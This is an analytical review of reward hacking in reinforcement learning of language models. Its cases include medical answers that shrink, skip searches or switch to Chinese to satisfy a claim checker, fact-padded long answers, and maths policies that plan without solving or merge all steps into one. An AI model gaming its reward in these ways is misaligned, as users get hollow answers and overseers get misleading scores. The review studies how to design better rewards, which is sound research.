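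The checker splits an answer into claims and compares each one with the retrieved passages. It labels a claim supported if the passages imply it, contradicted if they conflict with it, and neutral if they do neither. This kind of comparison is called natural language inference, or NLI. The reward for an answer is

$$R = r_{\text{base}} \cdot (1 + \alpha\,\phi) + P, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,p_k$$

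Here $K$ is the number of claims, $p_k$ is the checker's confidence in its label, and $s_k$ is +1 for a supported claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one. The factor $\alpha$ sets the checker's weight and equals 1 in the main experiments. An answer whose claims all pass with full confidence therefore earns double its base reward. (Ji and colleagues give $\phi$ a range of −1 to +1, which implies a lower limit that the formula does not show.)

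The base reward is a weighted average of three scores:

$$r_{\text{base}} = \frac{0.35\,\text{EM} + 0.15\,\text{F1} + 0.10\,\text{Fmt}}{0.60}$$

EM, for exact match, is 1 if the answer is the same as the reference answer apart from details such as capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. F1 measures how many words the two share. Fmt is a format score that depends only on the answer's length $\ell$ in characters:

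$$\text{Fmt} = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell = 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 < \ell < 20 \\ 0.5 + \dfrac{\ell - 20}{120} & 20 \le \ell < 80 \\ 1 & \ell \ge 80 \end{cases}$$

The last term, $P$, is a penalty of 0.5 if the answer lacks the required tags and 0.3 if it is shorter than 50 characters. Ji and colleagues added it only after the first answers had become too short.

Despite its small weight, the format score made up about three quarters of a typical base reward, and any answer of 80 characters gets it in full. An exact match is very unlikely, because the reference answers run to more than 500 characters and the model's answers to between 200 and 400. F1 averaged about 0.2, which adds 0.05 to the base reward, while a full format score adds 0.17. Ji and colleagues multiplied the two parts of the reward so that well-supported claims could not make up for a wrong answer. But an answer that has no words in common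 with the reference still gets a base reward of 0.17, which the checker can double.

### Short answers, no searches, then Chinese

The strongest checker, GPT-NLI, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini both to split answers into claims and to label them. With this checker, the average answer fell from 394 to 130 characters. (The number 394 also appears in the paper as the length of one example answer, so the starting average is less certain than the later ones.)

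In one example, a patient asks whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease. The model trained with GPT-NLI replied: "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker counted this as one claim and labelled it supported. The reply gives no reason, and "may not" tells the patient less about the risk than the "highly unlikely" in a longer answer from a model trained with another checker. It may still be enough for a reader who wants only a yes or no.

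Adding the penalty $P$ raised the average answer from 130 to 216 characters. This is a larger increase than we would expect from the formula, because 130 characters was already well above the 50-character limit. Many individual answers may have been below the limit until the penalty eliminated them.

The model then stopped searching in 98% of samples and answered from what it had already learned. The claim reward does not fully explain this. Ji and colleagues do not specify how training scored an answer with no retrieved passages, but in the evaluation such an answer has a support rate of zero. If training treated it the same way, a model that skipped the search gave up its chance of doubling the base reward. In Chen and colleagues' system, an answer without a search counts as unfaithful and loses all credit for a correct result.

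A bonus of 0.1 for searching, large relative to the base reward of about 0.2, brought the share of samples with a search to 96.6%. The average answer then shrank again, to 141 characters, possibly because claims could again fail a check against retrieved passages, so leaving out doubtful ones earned a higher reward.

Ji and colleagues then limited the number of searches, checks and turns according to the question's difficulty. With these limits, 64.4% of the answers were in Chinese, although all the training questions were in English. They suggest that Chinese answers were less likely to be contradicted by a checker with English instructions, while earning a similar F1. The claim about F1 is doubtful, since a Chinese answer shares almost no words with an English reference, but F1 contributed so little to the reward that losing it hardly mattered. Adding an instruction to respond in English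 and retraining the model removed the Chinese answers.

All three shortcuts also emerged in a run that Ji and colleagues trained without any countermeasures. The checker's reward levelled off at about step 50, answers shortened at about step 60, searches declined at about step 110 and non-English text appeared at about step 140. This complicates their description of a sequence in which each countermeasure exposed the next shortcut, although the countermeasures may have made some of the shortcuts more common.

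### Whether fewer claims mean fewer contradictions

Ji and colleagues explain the short answers by saying that fewer claims mean fewer contradictions. This would explain them if the reward subtracted points for each contradiction. But $\phi$ is an average, so leaving out claims that are as likely to pass as the rest does not change its expected value.

The gain must come from which claims the model keeps. The table uses illustrative F1 values to compare three answers to the same question, assuming full confidence, no exact match and at least 80 characters in each.

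| Answer | $\phi$ | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims: 7 supported, 2 neutral, 1 contradicted | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Only the 7 supported claims | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Only 1 supported claim | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.41 |

If all seven claims were certain to be supported, the model would earn the most reward by keeping them all. Uncertainty about which claims will be supported favors shorter answers. If each of the seven had an 80% chance of being supported and was otherwise neutral, the expected reward would be 0.39, compared with 0.41 for a single claim that was certain to be supported.

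Contradictions also seem too rare to account for much of the gain. One of the other checkers labelled almost everything neutral, so it put hardly any pressure on the model trained with it. Of that model's answers, 96.4% contained no contradiction, and GPT-4o-mini judged 80.1% of the claims supported. Suppose each of the remaining 3.6% of answers had one contradicted claim and four supported ones. Removing the contradicted claims would raise $\phi$ from 0.5 to 1 in those answers, but would raise the average over all answers by only about 0.02. Removing every claim without support would raise the average by about 0.2.

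Most of the gain therefore probably came from dropping neutral claims. A neutral claim has a weight of 0, so it lowers the average of any answer whose other claims average above zero. Neutral claims can also be true and useful, such as advice to see a dermatologist when none of the five retrieved passages mentions it. Counting the claims of each kind before and after answers shortened would test this directly, but Ji and colleagues report only lengths.

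### Four checkers compared

The checkers differ in how they split an answer into claims and how they label them. Likelihood-NLI splits the answer into sentences, and Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, picks each label from the probabilities it assigns. MedNLI-Cls also splits by sentence but labels with a small classifier trained on clinical text. Hybrid combines GPT-4o-mini's splitting with Meditron's labels. GPT-NLI's instructions discourage neutral labels.

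The table shows averages over 1,479 test questions. The support rate is the share of claims labelled supported. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to a physician's reference answer.

| Checker used in training | Support rate | BERTScore | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.538 | 0.191 |
| Likelihood-NLI | 0% | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| MedNLI-Cls | 54.0% | 0.600 | 0.215 |
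| Hybrid | 75.8% | 0.565 | 0.186 |
| GPT-NLI | 86.1% | 0.591 | 0.184 |

Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains better answers than a strong one. MedNLI-Cls had the best BERTScore and F1 without GPT-4o-mini, and its answer lengths stayed stable throughout training. GPT-NLI's support rate was 32 points higher, but its answers were no better, so the support rate was a poor measure of their quality.

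The ranking by quality is much less certain. Each result comes from a single training run, and Ji and colleagues accept that the BERTScore difference of 0.009 could be noise. Their other results suggest that the noise is larger than that. Likelihood-NLI labelled at least 97% of claims neutral, so $\phi$ was close to zero and the checker added almost nothing to the reward. With limits on searches and checks, the system using it scored 0.605, while a system with the same limits and a checker weight of exactly zero scored 0.576. These scores differ by 0.029 even though the two systems' rewards were nearly identical, but the feedback that the models read during training may also have differed.

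The measures of quality also depend on length. Because the references are longer than the answers, F1 tends to fall when an answer gets shorter, even if the missing words were of little use to the reader. BERTScore is also affected by length, but less so. The study had no human readers judge the answers, which is the only way to settle whether the short ones served patients worse.

The support rates are also reported inconsistently. Ji and colleagues state that GPT-4o-mini computed them, which would mean that GPT-NLI was tested with the same checker used to train it. Elsewhere they present the 54.0% as MedNLI-Cls's own verdicts, in which case the difference in support rates may partly reflect how strict each checker is. Another table gives MedNLI-Cls a support rate of 80.1%, but this may be a copying error, because other figures listed with it match the Likelihood-NLI row.

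A high support rate also doesn't always lead to the shortcuts. When Ji and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B with MedNLI-Cls, its support rate reached 85.3%, but its F1 was 0.217 and every answer kept the required format. They suggest that a smaller model has fewer shortcuts available. The support rate may also be a poor measure of how strongly a checker pushes the model, because dropping doubtful claims raises it. GPT-NLI's 86.1% could therefore be partly a result of the shortening rather than its cause.

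### Reducing the checker's weight

If a checker influences training too strongly, the natural response is to give it less weight. Ji and colleagues repeated the training with $\alpha$ at half and at double its usual value.

| Checker | $\alpha$ | Support rate | BERTScore | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NLI | 0.5 | 74.3% | 0.547 | 0.187 |
| GPT-NLI | 1.0 | 86.1% | 0.591 | 0.184 |
| GPT-NLI | 2.0 | 88.6% | 0.584 | 0.173 |
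| MedNLI-Cls | 0.5 | 46.4% | 0.531 | 0.220 |
| MedNLI-Cls | 1.0 | 54.0% | 0.600 | 0.215 |
| MedNLI-Cls | 2.0 | 32.1% | 0.545 | 0.142 |

Halving GPT-NLI's weight lowered the support rate by about 12 points and lowered BERTScore, while F1 barely changed. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that the shortcuts are built into the set-up and that tuning will not remove them. But they had predicted that BERTScore would fall steadily as GPT-NLI's weight rose and that MedNLI-Cls would be robust to the change, and neither happened. They also don't report answer lengths for these runs, so we can't tell whether reducing GPT-NLI's weight allowed longer answers.

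The way GRPO scales rewards within a group gives a mathematical reason to expect little from a lower weight. If all the answers in a group have the same base reward and no penalty, their advantages are

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{\phi_i - \text{mean}(\phi)}{\text{std}(\phi)}$$

and $\alpha$ cancels out. Halving the checker's weight then changes nothing, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The weight matters only to the extent that base rewards differ within a group, and here most of the base reward was a format score that was equal for all answers of 80 characters or more.

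### Other medical rewards built from claims

Claim-level rewards have worked better in other medical systems, although none of these comparisons is controlled. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined a reward for agreement with the evidence with a reward for correct diagnoses. On Llama-3.2-3B, the grounding score rose from 0.564 to 0.770, while the F1 for diagnoses fell only from 0.575 to 0.545.

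Chen and colleagues used the same base model and training algorithm (GRPO) as Ji and colleagues, but required every claim to reach a minimum level of support. If one claim fails, or if the summary of evidence is empty, the faithfulness score is −0.5 and a correct final answer earns no credit. This rule also favours short summaries, since one safe claim would satisfy it, but coverage appears to have improved. Physicians listed the claims that a good summary should contain, and the F1 between their lists and the model's claims was 82.6, compared with 58.7 for the model rewarded only for final answers. Even with perfect precision, an F1 of 82.6 requires a recall of at least 70%. The claims did not become vaguer either, with 2.3 specific medical terms per sentence compared with 2.1. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues had first trained the model to imitate well-supported examples,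 so it began with reasonably full summaries.

In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) write that a model can exploit a penalty on the share of false claims either by shortening its answer or by padding it with true but unimportant claims, which dilute the false ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports similar padding with true but irrelevant claims in long answers. Ji and colleagues' average could also reward padding. Adding ten supported claims to the ten-claim answer in the example above would raise $\phi$ from 0.55 to 0.78, though deleting its three weak claims instead would raise it to 1.

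To discourage padding, Dou and colleagues merge claims that repeat each other and weight the rest by importance. They measure importance as a claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the answer itself, so an irrelevant claim that has its own sentence can still get a high weight. To discourage shortening, they multiply the penalty by a factor that rises with the answer's score on its main task. The factor is below 0.01 at a task score of 0.75, one half at 0.85 and above 0.99 at 0.95, so a poor answer gains almost nothing by leaving out risky claims.

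A more direct method is to reward coverage. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o first listed the facts in each conversation. The reward was an F1 score combining the note's precision, checked against the conversation, with its recall of the listed facts. A note that states just one of 20 listed facts and nothing else has perfect precision but an F1 of 0.095.

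Training raised precision from 0.844 to 0.899 and recall from 0.646 to 0.692. On a second set of conversations, not used in training, precision rose by 0.022 and recall by 0.044. These scores came from the same evaluation tool that supplied the reward, but GPT-5, as a separate judge, also found fewer omissions in the trained model's notes. The method needs a list of what the output should contain. For a clinical note, the conversation provides that list, and the physicians' reference answers might have provided one for Ji and colleagues' questions.

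## Summaries and long factual answers rewarded for accuracy

Most open questions and news articles come without a list of what a good answer or summary should contain, so trainers have often rewarded accuracy alone. The short medical answers suggest that this reward makes text shorter. News summaries did get shorter when researchers trained a model this way, but when they trained one to answer factual questions at length, its answers contained more correct facts than before.

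### A reward at the end of the summary

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained Google's T5 models on XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC news articles in which each article's opening sentence serves as a summary of the rest. That sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article, and earlier research had found that the remaining text supported only 20% of these summaries. A model that imitates them learns to add details that are not in the text it is given.

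To correct this, the researchers first trained a model on the summaries in the usual way and then continued with reinforcement learning. The reward came from an NLI classifier, which estimates the probability that the article $x$ implies the summary $y$. The policy receives the logarithm of this probability at the token that ends the summary, and zero at every earlier token. A KL penalty holds the policy near the model it started as. The full reward for token $y_n$ is

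$$r(y_n) = (1-\alpha)\, r^{\text{NLI}}(y_n) + \alpha \log \frac{\pi^{\text{SL}}(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, x)}{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, x)}$$

where $\pi^{\text{SL}}$ is the starting model and $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ the policy. The second term is negative whenever the policy makes a token more probable than the starting model did.

With a consistent classifier, adding content to a summary can never raise the first term, because an article supports a summary that states two facts only if it supports both. Only the KL term protects the longer summary, and its strength depends on $\alpha$. By a standard result, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each summary by the summary's entailment probability raised to the power $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, and then rescales. The power is 4 for $\alpha = 0.2$ and 9 for $\alpha = 0.1$.

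Suppose the starting model writes a full summary 99% of the time and a shorter one 1% of the time, and the classifier gives the full summary an entailment probability of 0.5 and the shorter one 0.95. The best policy then writes the shorter summary 12% of the time if $\alpha = 0.2$ and 77% of the time if $\alpha = 0.1$.

### Shorter summaries that readers preferred

Roit and colleagues compared these two values of $\alpha$ on the largest T5 model (11 billion parameters). They also changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, using 0.3 with the stronger penalty and 1 with the weaker one. The last three rows of the table come from human ratings of summaries of 100 articles.

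| | Before reinforcement learning | Stronger KL penalty | Weaker KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Supported, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Tokens that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Fully supported, according to raters | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Captures the main idea | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |

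Summaries were 18% shorter with the weaker penalty. The temperature changed at the same time, so the table can't separate the two effects, but in a wider set of runs summaries got shorter both with a weaker penalty and with a higher temperature. The model used more of the article's words without copying long passages. A measure close to the average length of a copied sequence of words rose only from 0.79 to 0.98.

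Roit and colleagues looked at how the text changed in 60 cases where the classifier's verdict on a summary flipped during training with the stronger penalty. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a specific statement with a broader one, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

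This resembles the medical case, where answers also lost their doubtful parts, but here readers were better off. More of the summaries captured the main idea, whereas fewer would have if the policy had been removing essential content. The ratings are less informative about secondary details, because raters counted any non-central detail against a summary's conciseness and were not asked whether anything useful was missing. This matters little for a one-sentence summary of a news story.

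The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, did game the reward. Under the same settings that barely shortened the larger models' summaries, its summaries shrank to about half the length of the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, which makes the KL penalty a better guard. (Their test results list an average of 17.7 tokens for a small model, down from 20.5, so those probably come from different settings or an earlier point in training.)

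Training also removed less text when less of it was unsupported to begin with. On a set of Reddit posts, the classifier already accepted 94.1% of the starting model's summaries, and training shortened them by only 4%, from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens. A summariser that other researchers trained on human preferences averaged 37.1 tokens on the same posts, which is consistent with the usual bias of preference-based rewards towards length.

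The classifier accepted 94.7% of the summaries from the weaker-penalty model, but raters found only 56.6% fully supported. Most of the remaining errors were small invented details, such as a job title that the article never mentioned. The policy had learned to leave out the details that the classifier could detect.

These results are from 2023 and cover single sentences written by models that are now old. Later work mostly studies answers several paragraphs long. Almost every such answer contains some error, so a single verdict on the whole text is of little use.

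### FActScore and its length penalty

The best-known way to score long factual answers is FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced for biographies written by language models. It splits a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the answers. It measures precision but not coverage, as Min and colleagues acknowledge. FActScore is still in use, and Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt it with open models in *OpenFActScore*.

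A writer can raise this score by stopping early. All three systems that Min and colleagues examined made more errors in the later parts of their biographies. The researchers think this is likely because facts that come first, such as nationality and profession, are common in training data, and because early mistakes cause later ones.

The software that Min (2023) released with the paper therefore includes a penalty that the paper's definition lacks. If an answer has $n$ facts, the software multiplies its precision by

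$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n > \gamma \\ e^{\,1 - \gamma/n} & \text{if } n \le \gamma \end{cases}$$

with $\gamma = 10$ unless the user changes it. This has the same form as BLEU's brevity penalty, but BLEU uses the length of a reference for each text, whereas $\gamma$ is the same for every question.

| Supported facts / all facts | Precision | Penalty factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
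| 5 / 5 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 8 / 8 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 10 / 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 24 / 30 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The penalty rules out one-line answers but doesn't affect longer ones, so a policy trained on this score would still do best by giving about ten facts it was sure of, or roughly two sentences. The biographies in the original study averaged between 26 and 41 facts. An answer with no facts avoids the penalty because the software drops it from the average and reports the share of questions answered separately. That is reasonable in an evaluation, where someone reads both figures, but in training, the trainer would have to decide what reward an empty answer gets.

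The automatic version also doesn't penalize irrelevance, because it checks only whether each fact is true. In the original study, human annotators marked between 8% and 15% of the facts as irrelevant, and these counted against the score just as false ones did.

### A precision reward that produced more facts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a later tool of the same kind, VeriScore, as a training reward. VeriScore extracts the claims from an answer and checks each against Google search results. The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason at length before answering factual questions, and scored only the answer. Let $T$ be the number of claims in the answer and $F$ the number that the search results support. The reward is

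$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{answer beats reference answer})$$

or −1 if the output breaks the required format. The first term rewards precision, the second detail, and the third relevance. Setting $\lambda$ and $\mu$ to zero leaves only precision.

Chen and colleagues added the 1 in $T+1$ to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. An empty answer earns 0, a single true claim 0.5, and ten true claims 0.91. This penalty shrinks quickly as true claims are added, so an answer with three true claims and no false ones earns 0.75, slightly more than the 0.73 for an answer with 30 true claims and ten false ones. A policy could therefore still gain by cutting its answers to a few safe statements.

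Training with the precision term alone did not produce that result. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column is based on GPT-4o's comparison of each answer with the original model's answer to the same question.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
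| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision reward, the average answer gained 6.5 supported claims and lost 12 unsupported ones, so it made somewhat fewer claims overall than the original model's answer. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that optimising only for factuality made answers much shorter and less detailed. They may be describing earlier runs, because the answers in this table contain more supported claims.

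The shortening may have happened before reinforcement learning began. The researchers first had the original Llama write ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, then trained it to imitate the most precise answer to each. This raised precision to 55.9% but cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. Choosing the most precise answer tends to favor short ones, and the worked examples in the prompt also left out uncertain details. If the precision-only run started from this model, as the main run did, reinforcement learning raised the number of supported claims by 71%.

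The formula allows for this. Adding a claim that is true with probability $q$ raises the expected precision term whenever

$$q > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

For an answer with 30 true claims and ten false ones, adding a claim raises the expected reward if that claim has a better than 73% chance of being true. A general statement about the topic easily meets that standard, so the policy could raise its reward by adding safe claims as well as by cutting doubtful ones. Several features of the training probably kept the policy from shrinking its answers to three claims. A KL penalty discouraged large changes. The policy also learned by comparing only four answers to each question, so it could not learn to prefer very short answers unless it sometimes wrote one.

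### True statements that do not answer the question

Answers became more accurate and contained more true claims, yet GPT-4o preferred them to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues attribute this to facts with little bearing on the question. In one early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model answered that he was an immigration attorney and that it had no details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

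Adding the detail reward lowered the win rate to 36.9% and, unexpectedly, also raised precision. The researchers examined the answers and found more general statements that were true but irrelevant. A preference for longer answers, which GPT-4o may share with many other judges, cannot explain the decline, because these answers contained more claims than the original model's.

However, the detail term is unlikely to have caused such a large change. For an answer with 30 true claims and 10 false ones, one more true claim raises the precision term by 0.0064 and the detail term, at $\lambda = 0.01$, by 0.0003. The precision term therefore already rewarded padding about 20 times as much. Chen and colleagues report one figure for each setting and no measure of variation between runs, so part of the gap between the two rows may be due to chance.

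For the relevance reward, the original Llama model writes its own answer to the question, then judges whether the policy's answer is better. A win adds $\mu = 0.1$ to the reward. An answer with 30 true and ten false claims that loses the comparison would need about 25 more true claims to make up for it, so padding no longer raises the reward if it makes the answer lose. With precision and relevance rewarded together, the win rate rose to 54.4%, and the answers kept nearly all the gains in precision and supported claims.

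Adding a little weight on detail then gave 13% more supported claims and slightly lowered the win rate. Ten times as much weight gave 88% more supported claims than the original model, but the win rate fell below 50% again and unsupported claims increased. The formula predicts this increase, because at $\lambda = 0.1$ a further claim needs only about a 65% chance of being supported to raise the reward, down from 73%. Chen and colleagues present a reward with three parts, but their main model uses only precision and relevance.

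Keeping length similar was not enough to protect quality. The researchers had found that more factual answers tend to be shorter, so they also trained a model on pairs of answers in which one was more precise than the other but their lengths differed by no more than about 10%. The model's precision reached 67.8%, about the same as with the precision and relevance rewards, and its answers had slightly more supported claims than the original model's (25.7 compared with 23.5). However, its win rate was only 37.8%.

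The evidence that relevance improved is weaker than the evidence for precision. The "relevance" judge assesses general quality and rewards answers that beat the original model's. The win rate measures the same thing with a different judge. No people rated the answers. An example from the main model suggests that some padding survived. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model made up a founder and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out such claims, but it gave the address twice and noted that the hospital can handle emergencies.

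### When an accuracy reward shortens text

An accuracy reward shortens text when the policy has no safe claims to add. This is always the case when the checker gives one verdict on the whole text, as it did for the news summaries, because an extra claim can then lower the reward but never raise it. How much the text shrinks depends on how much of it the checker rejects and how strong the KL penalty is.

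If the reward is an average over claims, its effect on answers depends on what the checker accepts as evidence. The medical checker compared claims with a few retrieved passages, so a true but general remark often counted as neutral and lowered the average. VeriScore searched the web for each claim, so such a remark would usually pass. This may be why the medical reward shortened answers and the VeriScore reward filled them with safe statements. The two systems also differed in their base models, prompts and training, so a proper test would train the same model twice and change only the evidence available to the checker.

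When many safe claims are available, the reward may lengthen an answer usefully or only dilute it, depending on whether the score measures relevance. Later rewards address this in different ways. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines its goal as a weighted sum of precision, helpfulness and recall of facts relevant to the question, so irrelevant facts earn no recall credit. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a full score to a sufficient answer with no extra details. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a VeriScore reward with detail and relevance terms as a baseline. It describes those terms as a protection against overly short responses, although in Chen and colleagues' experiment the relevance term mainly countered padding.

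Rewarding coverage alone is no safer. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found that models rewarded for covering the points on a checklist wrote longer answers with more unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical questions, these answers won 10.6% of comparisons with the original model's. When the reward also required each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, the answers became shorter, covered about as many of the points, and won 68.0%.

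## Mathematical solutions rewarded step by step

A program can check the final answer to most mathematics problems, so trainers don't need a judge. But a reward for the final answer comes only once, so a twenty-step solution with a mistake only in its last line scores as badly as one that is wrong throughout. A problem without a known answer gives no reward at all. A process reward model, which scores each step, could help in both cases.

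*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes the basic design. People label the steps of written solutions as correct or incorrect, stopping at the first mistake, and a language model learns to predict the labels. The score for a whole solution is the product of the predicted probabilities that each step is correct. Like any score that requires every part to be correct, it tends to fall as solutions get longer. This bias does less harm when the score is used only to pick the best of several finished solutions, because the policy that wrote them was not trained on the score.

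Process reward models have a worse record in training. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 listed them among their unsuccessful attempts. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Stop Summation*. They trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 competition problems. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, with a blank line marking the end of each step. Their process reward model scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, slightly above the previous best of 56.5.

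Even so, the policies learned three ways to earn reward without solving problems. Some discussed the problem without solving it, some wrote the whole solution as one very long step, and some wrote no solution. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists reasoning without solving, and writing too few or too short steps, among the common forms of reward hacking.

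### Summed and minimum-based credit

A step affects what comes after it, so training needs a number for each step that also reflects the later ones. The usual choice is to add up the rewards from that step onwards. If a solution has $n$ steps and step $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is at most 1 and reduces the weight of distant steps. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum, in a method they call PURE. If $w$ is the step with the lowest reward, the credit is

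$$G_t^{\min} = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

So the worst step determines the value of the whole solution, and the steps after it get no credit or blame. The table applies both formulas, with $\gamma = 1$, to a nine-step attempt from the training runs. The first three steps only discuss the problem, and the steps with negative rewards contain mistakes.

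| Step | Reward | Summed credit | Minimum-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

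In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth approximation. They multiplied each reward by a weight and then added up the results as usual:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

A small $T$ gives nearly all the weight to the lowest reward. At $T = 0.1$, the value used in training, the first step in the table gets −0.66 instead of −0.70.

### Thinking without solving

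Leaving aside the baseline, summed credit makes the three thinking steps in the table more probable and all six solving steps less probable. Even the correct fourth step gets negative credit because mistakes follow it. The whole attempt earned 2.54, but its three thinking steps alone would have earned 2.71. Minimum-based credit makes every step up to the worst one less probable, much as a reward based on the final answer would if that answer were wrong.

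Cheng and colleagues give an example from a model trained with summed credit. The model had to add 1/cos² 10°, 1/sin² 20° and 1/sin² 40°, which total 12. It wrote seven steps with headings, proposing to rewrite the terms with identities, combine the constants and add up the results, but it never calculated anything. A plan like this contains few claims that the checker could find wrong.

The seven steps are empty, though they aren't short. When step rewards are summed, each extra step with a positive reward raises the total, so the policy gains from writing many safe steps. An earlier study, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), found that process rewards led to unnecessary steps and nonsensical text, and proposed bounding the total reward.

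With summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, even when Cheng and colleagues also rewarded correct final answers on some problems. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30.

They conclude that summation is the main cause of reward hacking with process reward models. A similar failure can occur without summation. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools over dozens of turns. Each turn's advantage combined the score of the finished edit with a language model's rating of that turn, but did not include the ratings of later turns.

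The ratings kept rising during training, but 44.1% of attempts ran out of budget before the agent finished, compared with 0.3% when only the finished edit earned a reward. The agent also made three times as many tool calls. It had apparently learned to keep inspecting and reasoning because each such turn earned a good rating. The ratings were useful early in training but harmful later. When Zhao and colleagues reduced their weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50, only 6.2% of attempts ran out of budget, and the overall score was 0.447, compared with 0.413 for rewarding only the finished edit and 0.334 for keeping the weight fixed.

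### One enormous step

The second failure came from the choice of baseline. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline $b$ from the reward of every step, where $b$ was the average reward per step in the other solutions to the same problem. For a solution with $n$ steps and a total reward of $R$, the first step's advantage is then

$$A_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i^{*} - b) = R - nb$$

Suppose a two-step solution and a five-step solution both have a total reward of 1.0, and $b = 0.2$. The advantage is 0.6 for the two-step solution and 0 for the five-step one. The policy can't change $b$, which depends on the other solutions, but it can choose the number of steps, $n$.

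It did so by no longer writing blank lines, so the whole solution counted as one step. In one example, the policy had to find the median to the base of an isosceles triangle with two sides of 34 and a base of 32. It wrote a long solution without blank lines, misplaced the triangle's corners and got $\sqrt{545}$ instead of 30. The reward model gave the entire text one score, which defeats the purpose of checking each step. Length bias here affected the number of steps, which the reward counted, rather than the number of words.

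The bias reverses if $b$ is negative. With $b = -0.2$ and the same total reward, the advantage is 1.4 for two steps and 2.0 for five. Under minimum-based credit, a solution's total is close to the reward of its worst step, so $b$ is negative when most of the other solutions contain a clear mistake. The baseline should therefore favour many steps on problems the policy usually gets wrong and few steps on problems it usually gets right. Cheng and colleagues describe only the bias towards few steps. This is consistent with their policies already being able to solve between 61% and 72% of MATH-500, a set of similar problems, before this training.

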